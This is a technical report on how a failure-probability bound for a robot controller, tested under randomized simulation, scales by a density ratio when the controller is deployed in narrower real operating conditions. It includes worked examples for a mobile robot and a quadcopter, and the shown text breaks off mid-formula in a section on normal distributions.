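# Carrying a failure bound from broad randomized simulation over to real operating conditions

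## What a failure bound from randomized simulation says

A controller is the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers often train and test controllers in simulation, where failures damage nothing and a computer can run thousands of trials in parallel. But a simulator needs values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction of a floor or the delay in a sensor, and a controller tuned to one guess at those values may fail on the real machine. Domain randomization is a common remedy. The engineer chooses a probability distribution over the uncertain quantities, and the computer draws new values from it at the start of every run, so the controller has to work under many different simulated conditions. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, trace the method to papers from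 2016 and 2017 that used broad uniform ranges that looked reasonable for each parameter. Researchers have since applied it to flying robots, robot hands and walking machines.

The same procedure can also test the controller. The controller is frozen and run under many freshly drawn conditions, and elementary statistics gives an upper limit on its failure probability from the number of failures. This limit can be very small, but it applies to conditions drawn with the simulator's frequencies, and conditions in a warehouse or on a hillside occur with quite different ones. Once the terms are defined, there is a definite mathematical answer to how much of the limit carries over.

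### Two distributions and a region

A condition is one complete setting of the randomized quantities. The simulator draws conditions for design or testing from the sampling distribution P. The deployment distribution Q is the distribution of conditions that the controller meets in real use. A violation is a run in which the controller breaks its safety requirement, and the violation region V is the set of conditions under which a given controller does so. V depends on the controller, so retraining the controller changes V. Tests in simulation measure P(V), the probability of a violation in simulation, but the robot's owner cares about Q(V), the probability of a violation in use.

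Neither number means anything until someone defines a violation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing controllers whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret, counts a run as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. It includes missed goals because a controller that ends every run immediately never breaks a safety limit but is useless. This wider definition makes V larger, so a bound on V also covers safety violations, while a bound on safety violations alone would not detect the useless controller.

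P is also a choice. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* lets P be either the actual probability of each condition or a weighting of how much each condition matters. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes its uniform P as a fixed reference measure, not the true distribution of states. Most broad uniform ranges in domain randomization are also weightings rather than actual probabilities, because engineers choose them to cover the conditions they want covered, without measuring how often each value occurs.

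### Two levels of probability

The standard guarantee is that P(V) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β. The violation bound ε limits the share of conditions, weighted by P, under which the controller fails. The confidence parameter β is the probability of drawing random samples that lead to a false bound. Suppose β is 0.05 and a controller's true violation probability is above ε. If many teams each tested that controller with fresh random samples, at most about one in twenty would get a clean result by chance and wrongly report the bound.

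The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β but in proportion to 1/ε. An engineer can therefore set β to 10⁻¹⁰ with relatively few extra runs, while each tenfold cut in ε takes ten times as many. No finite number of runs brings ε to zero, so the survey warns that rare but critical violations remain possible however high the confidence.

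### A fixed controller and N clean runs

Take a controller that nobody will change again, and let p be its true violation probability P(V). One independent run goes well with probability 1 − p, and N runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is larger than ε, that probability is smaller than (1 − ε)ᴺ. So choose ε to solve

(1 − ε)ᴺ = β,

and any controller worse than ε has less than a β chance of passing. The solution is ε = 1 − β^(1/N), which for large N is very nearly ln(1/β)/N. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

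Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CTBC*, trained a two-legged robot with wheels for feet to climb stairs, and measured its success in 100 randomized simulated environments for each step height. It succeeded every time on steps of 8, 10 and 12 cm. With no failures in 100 runs, ε is about 0.03 at 95% confidence, so a perfect score is still compatible with a failure about once every 34 runs. When there are k failures in N runs, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which GS and colleagues use. This bound is the ε at which a controller with violation probability ε would show k or fewer failures with probability exactly β. On 15 cm steps the robot's success rate was 98%, and two failures in 100 runs give an ε of about 0.062.

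Both calculations require independent runs, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode and draw all noise anew. The calculations also require test conditions that were not used in training. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, split 600 sampled environments into two halves, learned a policy on one and verified it on the other. They define a violation as performance below a guaranteed level, and the 300 verification environments gave a bound of 0.027 at 99% confidence. The formula above would give 0.015. Their bound is higher because they had to infer the policy's performance in each environment from recorded trajectories. The violation rates they then measured were between 0.002 and 0.005, well below the bound.

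Repeated testing can raise the chance of a false guarantee above β. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a loop in which the computer trains a controller on a set of scenarios, tests it on new ones, adds any failures to the training set and starts again. This is sensible engineering, but each new test gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. With twenty tests at β = 0.05, those chances can add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee. Running each of the twenty at β = 0.0025 keeps the total to at most 0.05, and raises ε for a test with no failures only from about 3/N to about 6/N.

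### A controller designed on the samples

Sometimes the designer wants a guarantee from the very samples that shaped the controller. The scenario approach provides one. It designs a controller to satisfy the requirement in every sampled condition and then bounds the violation probability on new samples. The designer has d adjustable numbers, for instance the gains of a feedback law, and picks the cheapest setting that meets the requirement in all N conditions. The problem must be convex: for each condition, any blend of two acceptable settings is itself acceptable, and the cost has no false minima. Campi and Garatti proved that P(V) ≤ ε then holds with confidence 1 − β whenever

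Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here N is the number of sampled conditions, d is how many numbers can be adjusted, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly i of N independent draws land in a region of probability ε, so the left side is the probability that fewer than d draws land there.

*Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) calls a sampled condition a support constraint if deleting it would change the solution. The number d matters because a convex problem with d adjustable numbers never has more than d support constraints. Removing all the other samples would leave the design unchanged, so in a sense they act as a test set. The earlier paper gives the example of finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points on a plane. The adjustable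 numbers are the strip's tilt, height and width, so d = 3, and the theorem gives a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip holds at least 99% of the probability, whatever distribution produced the points.

With d = 1, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the formula for a fixed controller. ε grows with d. At 300,000 samples and 95% confidence, it is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for d = 1, 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ for d = 10 and 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ for d = 100. Garatti and Campi later showed how to avoid some of this increase by counting the support constraints that actually appear in the finished design, often far fewer than d.

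The theorem does not cover neural networks because their training is not convex. Even if it did, the left side would equal 1 for any network with more weights than samples. The practical approach for a learned controller is to train it by any method, freeze it, and apply the fixed-controller formula to new runs.

### Any P, but only that P

P appears in neither formula, so the bound is the same whether P is uniform, a bell curve or a distribution that nobody can write down. Statisticians call such results distribution-free, meaning that the method works whichever P supplied the samples. The conclusion still applies only to that P. Moving the controller to a new place doesn't change N, d or β, so the formulas give the same result even if the bound no longer applies there.

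*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) measures how a related kind of calibrated bound holds up when conditions change. The method lets a robot policy abstain from acting, and aims to keep violations among the executed actions at or below 5%. Under the calibration conditions, the median violation rate was 2.7%, and the bound still held under several mild changes of task and setting. When the noise level rose to 0.25, outside the calibrated range, the rate rose to 8.7%, and at 0.30 it reached 11.2%. Some departures from P are therefore harmless, but an engineer cannot tell from the bound alone which ones are.

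### A robot with five randomized parameters

In this example, a mobile robot's engineers randomize five parameters, drawing each independently and uniformly from a wide range. The ranges below are invented but typical. They resemble those used by Li and colleagues and those in two papers on humanoid robots, *SSR* (2026) on crossing varied terrain and *Push the Limit* (2026) on sprinting.

| Parameter | Range in the example | A published range |
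|---|---|---|
| Floor friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.25 (*SSR*) |
| Payload | 0 to 10 kg | −2 to 12.5 kg of added mass (*SSR*) |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 20 ms | 0 to 20 ms of step delay (Li and colleagues) |
| Motor strength, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 (*SSR*) |
| Slope, as rise over run | 0 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.15 (*Push the Limit*) |

P is therefore the uniform distribution on a five-dimensional box, and P(V) is the fraction of the box's volume that V fills. The engineers freeze the controller and run it 300,000 times on fresh draws without a single violation. That number of runs is realistic, since *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports simulating 4,096 four-legged robots at once on one graphics card, and at that rate the whole test takes 74 batches. The fixed-controller formula gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/300,000), or about 10⁻⁵, at 95% confidence. If the allowed chance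 of error is one in a million instead, the same data give a bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The robot now works in one building, where the floor has one kind of surface, the loads are much alike, the motors are of a known age and the only ramp is gentle. These conditions occupy a small part of the sampled range, called the operating window, and Q puts all its probability there. The test established that V fills at most about a hundred-thousandth of the box, but not where in the box V lies. If V lies in a far corner, among icy floors and heavy loads, the robot never fails in this building. If V lies inside the window, the robot fails far more often than once in 100,000 runs. The 300,000 clean runs are compatible with both cases, and the highest failure rate they allow depends on a factor c, the largest ratio of the deployment density to the sampling density.

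### What has to stay the same

Any argument from P(V) to Q(V) assumes that V is the same in both. Whether a run fails must depend only on the sampled condition and on chance that behaves the same way in simulation and in use. Moving to deployment then changes how often each condition occurs, but not which conditions cause failure.

The allowance for chance matters because two runs with identical friction and payload can end differently, through sensor noise or a random push. Curcio and colleagues handle this by including the noise in the scenario, which they define as a starting state and the whole sequence of disturbances. Once the condition includes the noise, it determines the outcome, and V is again a well-defined set. If the noise also has the same distribution in both settings, P and Q differ only in the distribution of the five parameters.

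The assumption requires the simulator to get the outcome right for every condition that matters, so the real environment can't contain a relevant hazard that the simulator lacks, such as a wet cable across the floor. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the real system as one member of the simulated family, with unknown parameter values. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a small decision problem in which the assumption fails. Every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet the best policy under any training distribution over those simulators exceeds its cost limit in reality, because an action that is within the limit in simulation is slightly over it in reality. Reweighting the simulated conditions cannot fix this error, because the simulated outcomes themselves are wrong.

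## Multiplying the bound by the density ratio

Let p be the density of the sampling distribution P and q the density of the deployment distribution Q. The density ratio at a condition x is r(x) = q(x)/p(x). If r is 3 at some value of friction, the robot meets such floors three times as often in use as in simulation. The ratio bound c is the largest value that r takes anywhere. The rule for carrying a violation bound over to deployment is

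Q(V) ≤ c P(V) ≤ cε.

The proof is one line of integration. Since q is r times p, and r is never more than c,

Q(V) = ∫ᵥ q(x) dx = ∫ᵥ r(x) p(x) dx ≤ c ∫ᵥ p(x) dx = c P(V).

The test result justifies the step from cP(V) to cε. The argument does not depend on how the controller works, the number of parameters or the shape of V. It does require p to be positive wherever q is, because the test provides no information about conditions that the simulator never draws. The ratio bound c is at least 1, because r averages 1 over draws from P, and c equals 1 only when the two distributions agree.

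Suppose that, for the mobile robot with five randomized parameters, only floor friction has a different distribution in use. The simulator draws friction uniformly from 0.2 to 1.2, so p is 1 across that range. In the building, friction is uniform between 0.6 and 0.7, a tenth of the range, so q is 10 there and 0 elsewhere. Then c = 10. The 300,000 clean runs gave ε ≈ 10⁻⁵, so the robot fails in at most about one run in 10,000 in this building, still at 95% confidence. The value of c also depends on the shape of the density within the window. A triangular density over the same window would peak at 20, which would double the bound.

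### Deployment samples inside the broad sample

There is another way to read the rule. Because q is at most cp everywhere, the function p − q/c is never negative. Scaled up so that it integrates to 1, it is the density of some third distribution R, and

P = (1/c) Q + (1 − 1/c) R.

A computer could therefore sample from P by drawing the condition from Q with probability 1/c and from R otherwise. Simulators don't work this way, but their results have the same distribution as if they did, so about N/c of N broad samples can be treated as draws from Q. In the friction example, R is uniform over the part of the range outside the window, and about 30,000 of the 300,000 runs fall inside the window. If none of them fail, those 30,000 runs alone give a bound of 3/30,000, or 10⁻⁴, the same as before.

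The agreement is exact. A broad run has probability Q(V)/c of being a draw from Q that ends in a violation. The probability that none of the N runs is such a draw is (1 − Q(V)/c)ᴺ, and setting this equal to β gives Q(V) = cε.

Statisticians count samples the same way when they calibrate a predictor on one population and use it on another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that m calibration samples have an effective sample size of m/B in the worst case, where B is the largest density ratio. The worst case occurs when the ratio is always either 0 or B, as it is for a uniform operating window. When the ratio is high only on a rare set of conditions, the effective sample size is larger, because an average of the largest ratios replaces B.

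Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the mixture to define a subpopulation of size α as any Q that appears in P with a weight of at least α. A deployment with c = 10 is thus a subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the sampled conditions. They illustrate how to choose α with data on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% and corresponds to c = 20.

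### Failures where the ratio is largest

The test does not exclude a factor of ten, though that factor looks pessimistic because most violation regions will not lie entirely inside the window. Suppose the robot skids only when friction is between 0.65000 and 0.65001. Then P(V) is 10⁻⁵ and Q(V) is 10⁻⁴, exactly c times as large, and this controller would complete 300,000 runs without a violation about one time in twenty.

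No factor smaller than c works for every violation region V, because the largest density ratio, ignoring conditions of zero probability, equals the largest value of Q(A)/P(A) over all events A (*Rényi Divergence and Majorization*, 2010). To use a smaller factor, an engineer has to know something about V, such as its location or shape.

Once ε reaches 1/c, the bound cε reaches 1 and gives no information. The whole window has probability 1/c under P, so V could cover all of it without exceeding the violation bound, and the robot would then fail on every run in the building. The two-legged robot that climbed low stairs in 100 out of 100 simulated environments had ε ≈ 0.0295, so its bound is uninformative for any deployment with c = 34 or more.

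The mixture explains this because, at c = 34, a hundred broad runs contain about three draws from Q on average, and sometimes none. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) uses the fact that k broad draws include no draw from the narrow distribution with probability (1 − 1/c)ᵏ, and proves that no other way of pairing broad draws with narrow ones gives a lower probability when the narrow distribution is a window. For k = 100 and c = 34, this probability is just over 5%. The bound becomes empty exactly when the probability reaches β, because a controller that fails everywhere in the window, and nowhere else, then passes the test with probability β or more. With 300,000 runs, the bound becomes empty only when c is slightly above 100,000.

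### The worst tenth of conditions

The worst deployment with density ratio at most c puts all its probability on the 1/c share of conditions where the controller does worst. The average loss over such a worst share is called conditional value at risk. Li, Namkoong and Xia use a known theorem to show that the highest average loss over all subpopulations of size at least α is the conditional value at risk for the worst α share. If the controller either fails or succeeds at each condition, the worst 1/c share includes all of V when P(V) ≤ 1/c, and the average loss is cP(V). When P(V) is larger, the controller fails throughout that share and the average loss is 1.

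The rule can overstate the worst case when the outcome at each condition is partly random. Suppose a robot fails on 2% of runs over the slipperiest fifth of floors and never fails elsewhere. In simulation it fails on 0.4% of runs, so with c = 10 the rule gives a bound of 4% in deployment. But the failure rate on the worst tenth of floors is 2%, so the deployment failure rate can't exceed 2% if c = 10 and the random noise stays the same. To claim the lower figure, the engineer needs an estimate of the failure rate at each condition, which a total count of failures doesn't provide. Li, Namkoong and Xia fit a model of the average loss at each condition on part of the data, average its upper tail on the rest, and correct for the model's errors. They also look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst performance is still acceptable. The reciprocal of that size is the largest c for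 which the controller's worst performance is still acceptable.

### Guarantees for unnamed subgroups

The same arithmetic appears in a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019). A doctor gives each patient an interval that should contain the patient's response to a drug. The intervals can be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for everyone under 25. Barber and colleagues therefore ask for 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of patients. Restricting to such a subgroup raises the density by a factor of at most 1/δ, so δ corresponds to 1/c.

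One solution is to require much higher coverage overall. If the intervals miss at most a share αδ of all patients, they miss at most a share α of any subgroup that makes up a share δ of the population, even if every miss falls in that subgroup. For 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, the doctor needs intervals with 99.5% coverage overall, and these can be very wide. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that any method that achieves the subgroup guarantee for all distributions must produce intervals about as wide, on average, as these. As δ shrinks to zero, the requirement becomes coverage for each individual patient, and earlier results show that the expected width is then infinite. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later work, which mostly weakens the requirement or adds assumptions.

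The theorem is about the width of intervals, so it doesn't directly limit robot testing. It depends on allowing every possible subgroup, including ones made up of unrelated patients. Barber and colleagues show that good intervals are possible when the subgroups come from a simple family fixed in advance, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. An engineer who can name the operating window is in this easier position, and can count the failures among the runs inside it. If the broad test had failures but none were in the window, this count gives a better bound than the rule. If the broad test had no failures, the count gives almost the same bound as the rule, because only about N/c runs were in the window.

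### Working back from a target

An engineer usually starts with the deployment target η, the highest acceptable violation probability under Q. The rule delivers Q(V) ≤ η if the test establishes

ε = η/c.

If a frozen controller has no failures, the required number of runs is very nearly c ln(1/β)/η, which is proportional to c. The numbers below are for a target of one failure in a thousand at 95% confidence.

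| Ratio bound c | Violation bound ε needed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 |

So the test with 300,000 runs is just large enough for this target at c = 100. The same equation also applies to a completed test: with a given ε, the controller meets the target in any deployment with c ≤ η/ε.

If the engineer samples broadly and knows nothing about V, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to c, and better statistics cannot change that. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves, for systems that turn predictions into decisions, that reliably detecting a violation rate of ν takes a number of samples of order 1/ν. A controller with violation probability η in deployment may have a rate of only η/c in simulation, so the number of broad samples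 has to be of order c/η. Sampling from the window itself would avoid the factor of c.

### Why the confidence parameter stays the same

The factor c multiplies ε but not β, because the only random step is drawing the N test conditions. With probability at least 1 − β over those draws, P(V) ≤ ε. Whenever that holds, Q(V) ≤ cε follows by integration. This step requires no further sampling, so the second bound also holds with probability at least 1 − β.

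One test therefore covers every Q with ratio at most c simultaneously. Suppose a company sends the frozen controller to fifty warehouses, each with its own friction window and each with c ≤ 10. With 95% confidence, all fifty violation probabilities are at most 10ε. Fifty separate tests would each need a much smaller β to support the same joint claim. The company may choose the warehouses after seeing the test results, provided that nobody retrains the controller and c is still at most 10 for each one. But if the company estimates c from data, the probability that the estimate is wrong adds to β.

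The rule also works for a controller designed by the scenario approach. V then depends on the samples used to design the controller, but the inequality holds for every V, including this one. The designer replaces ε with η/c in Campi and Garatti's sum. With 300,000 samples and ten adjustable numbers, ε was about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, so at c = 10 the bound in deployment is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

If a proof shows that the controller never violates its requirement anywhere in the sampled range, then P(V) = 0, and multiplying by any finite c still gives Q(V) = 0. The ordinary scenario guarantee always leaves some allowance ε, but Samari and colleagues describe a search for guarantees that remove ε and connect the sampled problem directly to the one that requires success everywhere. Such a guarantee can still have a confidence parameter, but it no longer depends on c. It needs some information about what happens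 between the sampled points.

### From rescaled risk to a control experiment

This form of the rule goes back at least to Nemirovski and Shapiro's *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006). A chance constraint is a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. They considered cases where the designer knows only that the true distribution belongs to some family, such as all distributions whose density lies between γ₁ and γ₂ times that of a reference distribution. They proved that, for small α, satisfying the constraint with allowed risk α under every distribution in this family is equivalent to satisfying it with allowed risk α/γ₂ under the reference distribution. In this report's notation, γ₂ is c, α is η, and the rescaled risk is ε = η/c.

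They also showed that the factor is exact, meaning an event can be γ₂ times as likely under some member of the family, as long as the event's reference probability is at most (1 − γ₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁). With γ₁ = 0 this limit is 1/c, where the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. A positive γ₁ means the robot still meets the whole sampled range some of the time. If half its runs are in the friction window and half are under conditions drawn from P, then γ₁ = 0.5 and c = 5.5. A controller that fails everywhere in the window and nowhere else then fails on 55% of runs.

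Nemirovski and Shapiro were wary of sampling at small risks. In an investment problem with 66 variables, the sample-size formula then available required 209,571 samples at a risk of 0.5% and 1,259,771 at 0.1%. To allow for c = 5, a designer must make this same fivefold cut in risk. Campi and Garatti's later theorem reduces the requirements to about 20,000 and 100,000 samples, but the smaller risk still requires about five times as many.

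Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, combined the rescaled risk with the guarantees for sampled designs. They call the ratio bound the relative variation distance and denote it M. They recommend it for control because the permitted risk stays at 1/M of the target however small the target is, which is not true of the other distances they compare.

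They tested the prediction on a predictive controller, which uses a model to plan a short sequence of inputs that keeps a system within its limits. The system was a double integrator, a standard model of an object whose position and speed respond to a push, with a random two-dimensional disturbance. For the design, they drew 1,000 disturbances uniformly from a square spanning −0.2 to 0.2 in each dimension. For the test, they drew disturbances only from the four corner squares, where both components are between 0.1 and 0.2 in magnitude. These corners make up a quarter of the area, so c = 4. They ran each planned sequence on 40,000 trajectories to measure its violation probability, and repeated the whole procedure 800 times with a new design each time.

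The plan covered two steps with one input each, so the design had at most two support constraints. If the distribution doesn't change, the expected violation probability is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. The rule raises this bound to about 0.8%. The predicted bound was slightly above the observed violations, both on average and across the whole distribution of the 800 results, and it matched the shape of the histogram.

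This close match confirms the arithmetic, but it also reflects the choice of test. Heinlein and colleagues picked the corners as an estimated worst case because large disturbances push the system over its limits. Most of the violation region therefore lay where the density ratio was 4. If they had drawn the disturbances from a central square of the same total area, c would still have been 4 and the bound 0.8%, but the mild disturbances would probably have caused far fewer violations. A c of 4 is also far below the ratios at which the bound becomes uninformative.

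### A proof by rejection sampling

*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2024) reaches a similar guarantee with a longer proof. The proof uses rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Each condition x is drawn from P and accepted with probability r(x)/c. The accepted conditions have distribution Q, and on average one draw in c is accepted. The proof then calculates how many draws from P are enough to contain, with high probability, the N draws from Q that an ordinary guarantee under Q would need. In practice, the designer skips the rejection step and keeps all the samples, and the extra ones only add constraints.

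To control the number of accepted draws, Madhusudanarao and Singh apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. In its simplest form their answer is the larger of

2c² ln(1/δ₂) and 2cN,

where δ₂ is the allowed probability of getting too few accepted draws. The first term grows with the square of c. It appears because Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how little the count varies when acceptances are rare. They also show how to tune the calculation, but this cannot remove the square.

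For a target of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, with half of β assigned to each step, N is about 3,700. At c = 10, the term 2cN is the larger, and the method needs about 74,000 samples, compared with 30,000 for the direct argument. The squared term is larger when c exceeds about 1,000. At c = 10,000, it raises the requirement to about 740 million samples, compared with 30 million for the direct argument. The change in distribution does not itself require these extra samples. The mixture calculation also counts the draws from Q in the broad sample, but it averages over their number instead of requiring a minimum, and it gives exactly cε.

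The longer proof also has a gap. Adding constraints preserves a guarantee that covers every design satisfying the N accepted samples, and Madhusudanarao and Singh prove this case in full. But the scenario approach guarantees only the optimal such design, and extra samples can change which design is optimal. They state a scenario version and say that a similar proof works, but don't write it out. The direct argument avoids this difficulty by applying Campi and Garatti's theorem to all the samples under P, with ε = η/c, and then multiplying the resulting bound by c.

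## Calculating the ratio for narrow operating conditions

For uniform distributions on boxes, c is a ratio of volumes. Suppose the simulator draws n parameters independently and uniformly from ranges of width W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ. The sampling density is then 1/(W₁W₂⋯Wₙ) everywhere in the box. If real conditions are uniform on a smaller box inside it, with widths w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the deployment density is 1/(w₁w₂⋯wₙ) there and zero elsewhere. Dividing the second density by the first gives

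c = (W₁/w₁) × (W₂/w₂) × ⋯ × (Wₙ/wₙ).

Each parameter contributes one factor, the width of its sampled range divided by the width of its window. The window's position does not matter as long as the whole window lies inside the sampled range. If part of it lies outside, c is infinite and the rule gives no bound.

Suppose friction in the mobile robot's building varies from 0.6 to 0.8, payload from 4 to 6 kg, sensor delay from 8 to 12 ms, motor strength from 0.96 to 1.04 and slope from 0 to 0.03. Each window is a fifth of the sampled range, so c is 5⁵, or 3,125, and the violation bound of 10⁻⁵ from 300,000 clean runs becomes a deployment bound of about 3%. On average, only 96 of the 300,000 runs fall within all five windows. If each window is instead a tenth of the sampled range, c is 100,000, about three runs fall within all five windows, and the bound is practically 100%.

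The table gives c and the deployment bound cε after 300,000 clean runs, at 95% confidence. "None" means that cε exceeds 1.

| Parameters | c, windows of 1/2 | cε | c, windows of 1/5 | cε | c, windows of 1/10 | cε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002% | 5 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.004% | 25 | 0.025% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.03% | 3,125 | 3.1% | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0% | 9.8 million | none | 10¹⁰ | none |
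| 20 | 1.05 million | none | 9.5 × 10¹³ | none | 10²⁰ | none |

The violation bound ε is the same in every row, because the formula for a fixed controller does not involve the number of parameters. An engineer can therefore randomize twenty parameters instead of five without weakening the guarantee under P, but the extra parameters do weaken the guarantee when it is carried over to Q.

The 300,000 clean runs meet a target of one failure in a thousand only if c is at most about 100. With five parameters, the windows must then average at least 40% of the sampled ranges (geometric mean). With ten parameters they must average 63%, and with twenty 79%, which is hardly narrower than the simulated ranges. Current simulations already randomize this many parameters. The settings in *SSR* randomize 14 quantities, and windows of half the range on all 14 would give c = 16,384 and a bound of 16%.

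These figures assume conditions are uniform within the window. With triangular densities over the robot's five one-fifth windows, every factor doubles, so c rises from 3,125 to 100,000.

### Ranges for a real quadcopter

Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, give enough numbers to calculate c for a real 44-gram drone with four propellers. They measured its physical properties and trained neural networks in simulation to make it hover and do backflips. For training, they drew the properties uniformly from fairly wide ranges. To check the accuracy of their model, they simulated 4,096 copies of the drone with much smaller deviations, at most 2% for most properties and 2 mm for the centre of gravity. If Q is uniform over these narrower ranges, we get the following factors.

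| Property | Training range | Assumed window | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±10% | ±2% | 5 |
| Inertia | ±20% | ±2% | 10 |
| Thrust | ±20% | ±2% | 10 |
| Torque | ±20% | ±2% | 10 |
| Centre of gravity, two horizontal directions | ±1 cm | ±2 mm | 25 |

The product is 125,000, so 300,000 clean runs over the training ranges would give no bound for this drone. This figure is low. It treats inertia as a single number, but if inertia varies separately about three axes, c is 12.5 million. It also leaves out motor response and a measurement offset of up to 15°, for which Gräfe and colleagues give no narrower band. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that they vary as much in use as in simulation.

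The 2% band is a modelling choice, not a measurement from a fleet of drones. Doubling the width of every window would reduce c to 1,953 and give a bound of 2%. A factor of two in window width therefore determines whether the test gives an informative bound, and engineers rarely know the spread of real conditions that precisely.

A small hardware change can also put the drone outside the sampled ranges. Removing the propeller guards reduces the mass from 44 to 40 grams, which is still within the 10% range. But it cuts the inertia about one axis by 45%, far outside the 20% range, so a test centred on the drone with guards gives no bound for the drone without them.

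The wide ranges helped in training. Gräfe and colleagues found that the real drone hovered an average of 43 mm from its target when its controller was trained on the full ranges, compared with 285 mm when it was trained without randomization. Engineers can train on wide ranges and still test the frozen controller on narrower ones.

### Parameters that do not affect failure

Only parameters that affect failure count towards c. If a condition consists of y, which affects whether a run fails, and z, which does not, then V contains every condition whose y lies in some set A, whatever the value of z. So P(V) is the probability of A under the sampling distribution of y, Q(V) is its probability under the deployment distribution of y, and the proof of the rule works with the densities of y alone. For independent parameters on boxes, this removes the factors for z from c. If payload and slope have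 no effect on the robot's failures, windows of one tenth give c = 1,000 instead of 100,000, and the same 300,000 runs give a bound of 1%.

When two parameters matter only in combination, the engineer can calculate c for the combination. For example, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that a joint's viscous friction and one of the gains in its motor controller can cancel each other, so a designer needs to randomize only one of them. Suppose two parameters are uniform between 0 and 1 in simulation and between 0.45 and 0.55 in use, and only their sum matters. For the pair, c is 100. The density of the sum is highest where the sum is 1, and its value there is 1 under P and 10 under Q, so c for the sum is 10. Calculating c for a combination never makes it larger, because V is then limited to events that depend only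 on the combination.

The quadcopter equations of Gräfe and colleagues are a real example. Forces appear only divided by mass, and torques only divided by inertia. Multiplying mass, inertia, thrust and torque by the same number leaves the flight unchanged, so the flight depends only on three ratios of these properties. Using these ratios reduces c by a factor of about 5, to about 25,000, which gives a bound of 25%.

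For a learned controller, the soundest reason to drop a parameter is that it cannot affect the simulated motion, the network's inputs or the definition of a violation. The six-legged robot of Hu and colleagues walks without cameras, so errors in camera position or angle could not affect it. They would matter for a robot like the one in *SSR*, which uses depth images.

Experiments are much weaker evidence that payload has no effect. If the controller fails once in 100,000 runs and an engineer repeats each run with a different payload, both runs in nearly every pair will succeed whether or not payload matters. The two outcomes can differ only if at least one run fails, so the probability of a difference is at most 2P(V). Finding no difference is therefore another result about P, with a margin of error similar to ε that must also be multiplied by c.

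Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a single network to fly many different quadcopters and tested it on ten real ones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg. They argue that the network only has to work out the combinations of physical parameters that affect flight, such as the ratio of thrust to weight. A linear model could predict this ratio from the network's internal state (R² = 0.949), which shows that the network encodes the ratio but not that its failures depend only on it.

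Intuition about which parameters matter can also be wrong. Designers usually leave out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move, because it is tiny on most robots. Hu and colleagues measured it at 0.13% of maximum torque in a leg motor of a common four-legged robot, and at 0.98% in their own waterproofed one. Their robot could walk backwards but fell when walking forwards if the randomization left out static friction. When they included it, the robot walked steadily and climbed stairs.

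The answer also depends on what counts as a violation. With little or no randomization, Gräfe and colleagues' drone still flew level but held its height poorly, which they attribute to small errors in mass and thrust. An engineer who counts only tipping over as a violation has a better case for dropping those two parameters than one who also counts height errors.

### Bell curves

When P and Q are normal distributions, the density ratio varies smoothly and c is its value at the highest point. Let P have mean μ_P and standard deviation σ_P, and let Q have mean μ_Q and standard deviation σ_Q. The logarithm of the ratio is

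ln r(x) = ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + (x − μ_P)²/(2σ_P²) − (x − μ_Q)²/(2σ_Q²).

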